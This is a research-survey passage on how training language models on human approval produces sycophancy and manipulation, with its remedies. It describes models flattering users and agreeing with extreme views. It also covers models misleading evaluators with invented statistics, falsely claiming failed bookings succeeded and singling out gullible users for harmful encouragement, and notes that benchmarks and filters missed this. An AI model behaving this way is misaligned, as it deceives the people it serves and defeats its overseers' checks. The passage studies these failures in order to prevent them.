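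The results in practice were more mixed. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers generated up to 32 answers and used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. The reward model gave high scores to many qualities besides agreement, and some of them made agreement less likely.

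The Claude 2 reward model's scores also depended on whether a correction explained the mistake. The researchers compared replies to 266 misconceptions. People wrote the bare corrections, and a language model wrote both the corrections with explanations and the persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The reward model scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer. On the most difficult misconceptions, it still scored the agreeing answer higher almost half the time. Human raters also sometimes preferred the persuasive agreeing answer.

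Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy only partly to raters. The models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. They criticised the reward model for failing to remove the sycophancy, as one that strongly penalised it would have done.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 a change in approval signals seems to have altered the behaviour of ChatGPT, a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had recognised a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

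OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates using several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

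A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives 1 point for correcting the user and none for agreeing, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do the reverse. If the main signal's weight falls from 55% to 45%, agreeing starts to score higher than correcting, and training pushes the model toward agreement. Real signals overlap much more than these two, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

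OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and chose to trust the positive results. A trial that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to detecting that the model has learned to please them. Engineers testing a driver monitor can at least compare its output with video of where the driver was looking.

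In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The thumbs-up button records only a person's first reaction. Someone may press it for a flattering reply today and be sick of flattery in a month, or be worse off for having believed the reply.

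OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval signals can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, because the company had no obvious reason to blame its own use of customer feedback. The account does not isolate the cause, because several things changed at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If memory does contribute, it may be because stored facts about a person help the model predict what they will welcome.

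The explanation gives no sycophancy score from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give people more choice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. The reasoning is the same as in the two-user example, except that here the user could make the choice openly.

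### Comparing models before and after

Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, which lets outside researchers measure when sycophancy appears. The first stage is usually a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Everything after that is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Preference optimisation follows, using either a separate reward model or a method such as DPO, which adjusts the language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only preference optimisation is approval training in the strict sense.

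Studies of this kind have reached contradictory results. In 2022 Perez's group found that large base models already agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2025 Hong's group found that chatbots gave in to repeated pressure more often after alignment training. In 2026 Genadi's group reported that small base models dropped their answers about half the time when challenged, while Gupta's group reported that base models hardly gave in at all. Blank's group found that year that the behaviour grew mainly during preference optimisation.

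Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for much of this disagreement in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They either put a wrong suggestion before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or let the model answer first and then objected.

They also separated how strongly a model held an answer from how far a suggestion moved it:

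gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%. The gap between them, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln 8, or about 2.1. A second model gives them 50% and 30%, a gap of about 0.5. A suggestion that shifts both gaps by 1.5 toward the suggested answer changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although it influenced both equally. A researcher who only counted changed answers would call the first model less sycophantic.

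Post-training made the typical gap between a model's first and second choices about two to twenty times as large. This made released models look more resistant to a suggestion in the prompt than their base models, even though the suggestion shifted them at least as much. The larger gap would also make a model more likely to keep a wrong answer when a user correctly disagreed.

Every base model already responded to suggestions in the prompt, and how much depended on who made them. A suggestion from a professor in the subject had more influence than one from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. The most influential sentence was the user's own "I insist the answer is" followed by a letter. Yao and colleagues compared the order of influence in each base model with the order in the released models derived from it, and the two agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons. Much of the effect was priming,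 since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

This is good evidence that models can infer things about people from text without any training on approval. Base models learn from writing in which professors are right more often than strangers, so they would predict text badly if they ignored the speaker. In three of the five families, post-training increased the influence of the professor and the user. Their statements then multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly 7 to 55 times more than a bare mention did. In the models based on Llama 3.1, their influence stayed about the same after post-training.

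Objections in conversation gave a very different result. After a correct answer, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and names no alternative. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the firmly held ones. Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

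If the user's reply instead named a wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. The same sentence changed only 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question. Some models switched nearly as often when they had been almost certain as when they had been guessing. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a system that treated the objection as evidence would need a stronger objection to give up a firmer answer. The released Qwen2.5 model was an exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

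These results support the claim that post-training determines how a model uses what it infers, but they only partly support the claim that training on approval is to blame. In Tülu 3, one of the families with published stages, models gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimisation, and DPO then reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, the behaviour increased at every stage. The example answers used in fine-tuning may have included many apologies to users who objected. People probably wrote or selected those examples because they liked them, which is a kind of approval, but fine-tuning on them does not fit a model to raters' choices.

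The decrease in Tülu 3 is consistent with the mathematics, because preference optimisation raises agreement only if the preferences reward it, and can lower agreement if they reward standing firm. So no one can predict a model's sycophancy just from knowing that its developer trained it on approval.

The study measured a single letter in each answer and mostly used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. Larger versions of two model families gave similar results when the prompt contained a suggestion. The models did not reason before answering, and each conversation had two turns. The researchers did not examine personal dilemmas, where Cheng and colleagues found the assumption that people want comfort.

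### Were the models just copying human conversation?

Cheng and colleagues' explanation for those dilemmas is that models learned what people want from each other, which differs from what people want from a machine. This explanation does not involve raters.

To test this, they showed crowdworkers questions and asked what kind of support each called for. Some workers imagined putting the question to an AI system, while others judged what the writer was seeking from other people. For questions the researchers wrote to seek validation indirectly, 94% of responses about humans were for reassurance or emotional support, compared with 58% of those about AI. For Reddit posts about who was in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. Models' scores for "seeking validation" averaged above 0.72 on the same material.

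The difference is real, but the wording of the questions may account for some of it. One group was asked what the writer was seeking and the other what they themselves would expect, and people may want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get it. A broader test with more closely matched wording also found that annotators expected more information and practical help from AI. Even in the AI condition, though, more than half of the responses named reassurance or emotional support. A model that predicted people expected comfort would often be right, whether or not comfort was good for them.

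The experiment's main weakness is that it measures people's expectations and does not trace where the models' assumptions came from. Testing base models would be more direct. If they already contained the assumption that a person with a dilemma wants reassurance, and acted on it as strongly as the finished chatbots, human conversation would be enough to explain it. If post-training strengthened the assumption or its effect on the answers, the examples and approval signals used in it would be part of the cause.

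The two causes may also be hard to separate because raters may judge a model's reply as they would a friend's. A rater who reads a message about a painful wedding, for example, may choose the kinder reply. The reward model would then learn a norm that the base model had already picked up from human writing, and training would reinforce it. Better sampling of raters would not help if they all judged this way. The developer would have to ask raters a different question, such as which answer the message's writer would, a month later, be glad to have received from a machine.

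Researchers could use existing tools to compare these explanations. They could train Cheng's probes on each published stage of a model such as OLMo 2, then steer each version by the same amount and see how much its answers changed. If an assumption was present from the start but affected answers only after preference optimisation, that would be the clearest sign that approval training had taught the model to use it.

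## From predicting approval to influencing the person who gives it

A chatbot can win approval by guessing what a person likes and supplying it, without changing that person's opinions. Because people rate an answer after reading it, the answer may also change what they notice or believe before they rate it. Suppose a student asks whether an essay's argument is sound. The model could learn that this student enjoys praise. It could also learn that an invented quotation makes students think a weak argument is sound, so they approve of the answer because it misled them. The developer sees only a good rating in both cases.

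Misleading a judge can pay better than improving the answers. If every answer is either right or wrong:

approval rate = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

In an invented example, half of a model's answers are right. The judge approves 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 55%. If the model got 80% of its answers right, the rate would rise to 64%. If it still got only half right but its wrong answers became as convincing as its right ones, the rate would rise to 70%.

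Training rewards this kind of influence when people give their approval after the system has acted on them and no independent check corrects their judgment. If weather forecasts were scored against the next day's weather, a more persuasive forecast would not score higher, because readers' opinions would not affect the score.

According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a system has an incentive to influence people if its actions can affect its reward by changing their beliefs, moods or preferences. The planners that faked failures or gave false advice had such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on this incentive, because its training was too short, its data too limited or its abilities too weak. Planning over a longer period also creates more opportunities to influence people, since a recommender system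 cannot get someone addicted with a single suggestion.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether training leads models to influence their judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which included running it on their own test cases if they wished. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after approval training.

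For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

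| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely increased. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

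Evaluators' comments and the model's outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the model argued consistently for one side and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

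No person judged the programs during training, so the programming model cannot have learned from people's reactions. It learned to pass simple tests, which people also use to check programs. The passage model also trained against a stand-in for human judges. In both tasks, the stand-in shared a weakness with people, and that was enough for the model to mislead people.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reported serious problems in the code for this experiment. The reward models' input left out the passage, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever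 the question.

They then fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model that could process the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The reward model still represented people's preferences, but giving correct answers was now the easiest way to get a high reward.

Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because human judges in a hurry cannot read everything either. That is a fair reason to limit what the judge sees, but it does not explain why the model should answer questions about a text it has not seen. They had also described the set-up as standard practice, and the paper mentions neither limitation.

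The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for the whole effect. But when they withheld it again from the newer model, accuracy fell to near chance and the misleading pattern of reward rising as accuracy falls did not return, so the choice of model or another of their changes must have mattered. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

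The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment is still good evidence that a model can become more misleading without anyone intending it. But it only weakly supports the claim that this happens when developers give the model and its judge the information they need.

### Finding the susceptible two per cent

The second experiment concerned users instead of hired evaluators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users played by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations and then learned from those with especially good or bad reactions.

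| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | Having taken the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
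| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this training.

Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. The background text implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It also targeted these users when the text did not say that they were gullible, so it could pick them out by other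 cues.

Telling users apart increased the model's approval here, as it did with the support-seekers and fact-checkers. The model gained approval from the 2% without losing any from the other 98%.

Rare targeting is also hard to notice. If 2% of users are susceptible and a developer reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that none of them involves a susceptible user. On standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model, and even models trained entirely on susceptible users often showed little change.

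Williams and colleagues also let the model write private reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. A developer would rarely have found an admission of bad motives there, though such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

### Do simulated users prove anything?

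Critics can object that the result was built into the experiment, because the researchers instructed one language model to reward harmful answers and another learned to provide them. The result therefore provides little evidence of what people would reward.

Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such people would be enough. They expect one to exist because some people like to have their opinions confirmed, some react to an answer before its bad effects appear, and a few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose. Users in the booking example don't even need to be gullible, because they cannot see that the booking failed. Williams and colleagues also argue that repeatedly releasing a manipulative model to collect people's ratings would be very costly and possibly unethical.

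The simulated-user study's remaining argument is now weaker. The study cited Wen's experiment as evidence from real people and called that evidence conservative, because a model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge it and so cannot exploit that person's particular weaknesses. But Carroll, who worked on the simulated-user study, later co-wrote the critique of Wen's experiment. The critique still accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and says this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a plausible example.

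The simulation's strongest evidence is about the training method. If susceptible people exist, react as the simulated ones did and reveal themselves in what they write, then even a simple training method can find them. The simulation cannot show how many people meet those conditions, and the researchers call their advice setting unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than conversations of one or two steps. They therefore have no evidence about influence that builds up slowly.

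This matters if companies or regulators want to act on such results. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies in this field need better evidence before critical safety decisions can depend on them.

### What agreeable answers do to people

Researchers can study the effect on people without training a manipulative model by giving some people sycophantic answers and others less agreeable ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by another team led by Myra Cheng, includes an experiment in which people talked live with a chatbot about a conflict with someone else. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on the study's rating scales, adjusted for participants' personality, background and attitude to AI. The intervals are calculated from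 the published standard errors.

| What participants rated | Effect of sycophancy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.06 | 0.81 to 1.30 |
| How likely they were to repair the relationship | −0.51 | −0.78 to −0.25 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.38 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| How likely they were to use the chatbot again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | +0.30 | 0.14 to 0.47 |
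| Moral trust in the chatbot | +0.31 | 0.12 to 0.51 |

The sycophantic answers left people more convinced they were right and less inclined to make up with the other person, and people rated these answers more highly. A developer who used those quality ratings as a reward would train the model to have this effect on people.

The table does not show that people gave higher ratings because their opinion of themselves had changed. They may have liked the agreement from the start, in which case the ratings would reward agreement and the change of opinion would be a side effect. The researchers could test this by checking whether the people whose opinions changed most also gave the highest ratings. Because the table compares two kinds of answer, part of the difference may also come from less agreeable answers making people doubt themselves. Finally, people reported what they intended to do, which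 may differ from what they did.

Citing this study, Cheng and colleagues add that sycophancy had a worse effect on people who saw AI as more objective. A chatbot's agreement may therefore persuade such people more than a friend's would.

### Scoring answers against facts

One remedy is to take people's reactions out of the score. Wen and colleagues tried this by rewarding the passage model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average. They had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and people's tendency to accept wrong outputs grew much less than under the original training.

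On the passage questions, the remedy's reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". A model can therefore become more accurate without helping people tell when it is right. On programming, by contrast, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth more closely.

A check that does not depend on people's reactions also has to be hard to pass with a wrong answer. Wen's original programming reward was automatic and no evaluator could influence it, but it used only two simple tests, which were too weak. Using all the tests made a large difference. Developers may also be able to keep human preferences in the reward if they give the judge the relevant facts, as Chandna and colleagues did by restoring the passage.

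Neither approach helps much with the person whose friend did not invite them to her wedding, because there is no answer key for who was in the right or how much comfort to offer. A developer could still check any factual claims in the reply and ask for a rating later, once the person knows how things turned out. A late rating would work well for the ticket booking, because the user would have discovered at the airport that no ticket existed. It would work less well for the wedding if the person never learned the friend's side of the story. None of these experiments tested delayed ratings.

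### Filtering the training data

Developers could also keep the human reactions but remove conversations in which the model behaved badly. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful behaviour in each conversation before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions did not always add their benefits together.

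In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was worse in one respect, because a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket does not exist but may never suspect that a software error prompted the advice against the trip.

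Some invented figures show why this happens. Suppose 90% of users approve when the chatbot claims success, 60% when it talks them out of the trip, and 20% when it admits the error. If the filter removes nearly all the false claims but few of the attempts at dissuasion, dissuasion becomes the most rewarded behaviour in the remaining data. Admitting the error still earns less approval, so training still discourages it. The developer would also have to raise the reward for admitting the error, for instance by rewarding accurate reports of what the booking tool returned.

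The filter caught more of the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style and political conversations, where the behaviour was more obvious. Even there, the model could learn it from borderline examples that the filter had passed as harmless.

Williams and colleagues also mixed standard safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations decreased little, even when these examples made up to 75% of the data. The model did better on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy was working.

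Sometimes preference data contains almost no sycophantic answers to filter out. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Goodfire, examined the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during preference optimisation. A language model classed fewer than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than preferred. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy probe reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly.

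The likely cause is that the developers made most of the pairs by taking the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so training may teach OLMo the general difference between the two models, even though hardly any single answer looks sycophantic. This can happen without anyone approving of flattery, so it differs from a model learning to influence its judge, but a developer looking only at the finished chatbot could easily confuse the two cases.

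### Giving no credit for changing the person

Developers could write an objective that doesn't reward manipulation, instead of searching for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Developers can remove the incentive to manipulate, by limiting what the system can do to people or heavily penalising any influence on them, or they can hide it, by having the system plan as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state.

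A 2022 proposal from Farquhar's group belongs to this family. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the designer first names the "delicate state", the parts of a person that the system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. The designer can then specify the state's "natural distribution", or how it would be without the system's influence.

In an invented example, users ask about a business plan and approve of an answer if they agree with it when they rate it. Without influence, 40% of users would think the plan is good and 60% would think it is bad. After an enthusiastic answer, 80% think it is good, and after a critical answer, 65% think it is bad.

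| | Approval after the answer has changed people's minds | Approval if beliefs had stayed as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic answer | 80% | 40% |
| Critical answer | 65% | 60% |

Ordinary approval training favours the enthusiastic answer, while an objective based on the second column favours the critical one because the system gets no credit for talking people into the plan.

The objective removes the reward for changing people's beliefs but still rewards agreeing with them, so it would not prevent ordinary sycophancy. In the example, if 60% of users had already thought the plan was good, enthusiasm would score higher in the second column, even for a terrible plan.

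It also gives no credit for beneficial changes. A good tutor changes what students believe, and a doctor's explanation may calm a patient. The designer would have to decide which changes to allow and estimate what people would have thought without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues note that people's initial state is a poor substitute for that estimate, because people change anyway, often for the better.

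Hiding an incentive also does not prevent influence, because a system that ignores its effect on someone's mood can still depress them by accident. Williams and colleagues reviewed such proposals and were unsure whether any would be enough to avoid harm without unrealistic assumptions. They did not test any in their experiments.

### Changing how the model uses its picture of the user

A chatbot could recognise that someone wants agreement without agreeing for that reason. Fel and colleagues tried to train this separation into OLMo 3. They first found a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophantic answers, then added a penalty during preference optimisation:

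training loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (reliance²)

Reliance is an estimate of how much the model's preference for one answer over another depends on that direction. The setting λ controls the penalty's strength. Because reliance is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty. The model can still represent sycophancy internally, but it is penalized for basing its preferences on it.

Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking the model factual multiple-choice questions, telling it that its answer was wrong and counting how often it changed the answer. With the best version of the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before preference optimisation, and kept nearly all the improvement on six tests of general ability. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Data filtering and two other methods reduced sycophancy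 only by preventing the model from learning some of what it was supposed to learn, much as slower training would have.

The penalty prevented an increase in sycophancy but did not remove any that remained from earlier training. Several other ways of calculating reliance failed. The test also used only factual questions, and a model could do well on it by never changing its answer, even in response to a valid correction.

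Training against an internal measure can also make that measure less reliable, because the behaviour may survive in a form the measure no longer detects. Here the original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy, and its score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A newly trained probe still detected sycophancy perfectly, so developers who use this method should retrain their detectors.

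Steering avoids retraining the model, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues it did little to reduce factual errors. They also warn against applying the same shift to every user. A chatbot that always treats its user as wrong would be as unreliable as one that always treats the user as right.

Users could also see and correct the estimate. A person who knows the chatbot has classed them as wanting reassurance can allow for that when reading the answer, or change the setting. An earlier dashboard let people do this for traits such as age and education, but Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test one for assumptions about what people want. Their results suggest some caution, because asking a model to write out its assumptions before answering could make the answer more sycophantic.

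Training on approval of the displayed estimate is also risky. People may prefer to read that they are "seeking an honest assessment", and a model could learn to display that while continuing to reassure them. An estimate read directly from the model's activations would be less exposed to this risk than a description the model writes.

### Checking the people who check

If reviewers approve wrong answers because they are tired or careless, developers could monitor them, as carmakers monitor drivers. Wen and colleagues took similar precautions. They hired 45 people for the passage questions, gave each of them ten practice items and kept 35, rejecting those with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. They kept 10 of 20 candidates for programming. Some rejected candidates had submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's, and others had written invalid tests and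 then declared the program wrong.

The researchers also checked whether reviewers made less effort after the model's training. On the passage questions, reviewers used the full three minutes both before and after. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Even so, between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the training.

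A monitor that measured only time and activity would have rated these reviewers at least as attentive as before. Like a driver who watches the road but misunderstands the traffic, they needed something other than a reminder to pay attention. More time, the full set of tests or someone to point out weak evidence might have improved their judgement, though Wen and colleagues did not compare such aids. They also did not compare screened reviewers with unscreened ones, so the study cannot show how much screening helped. Nor did they test how accuracy changes over a long shift.

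Developers can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by planting outputs they know are wrong among the real ones. The result depends on which model produced the planted errors. In the programming task, reviewers approved 29.6% of the original model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. A developer who kept planting the original model's errors would conclude that reviewers missed about three in ten, when they were missing nearly half of the trained model's errors. The planted errors therefore have to come from the current model, and someone with more time or better tools than the reviewers has to find them first.
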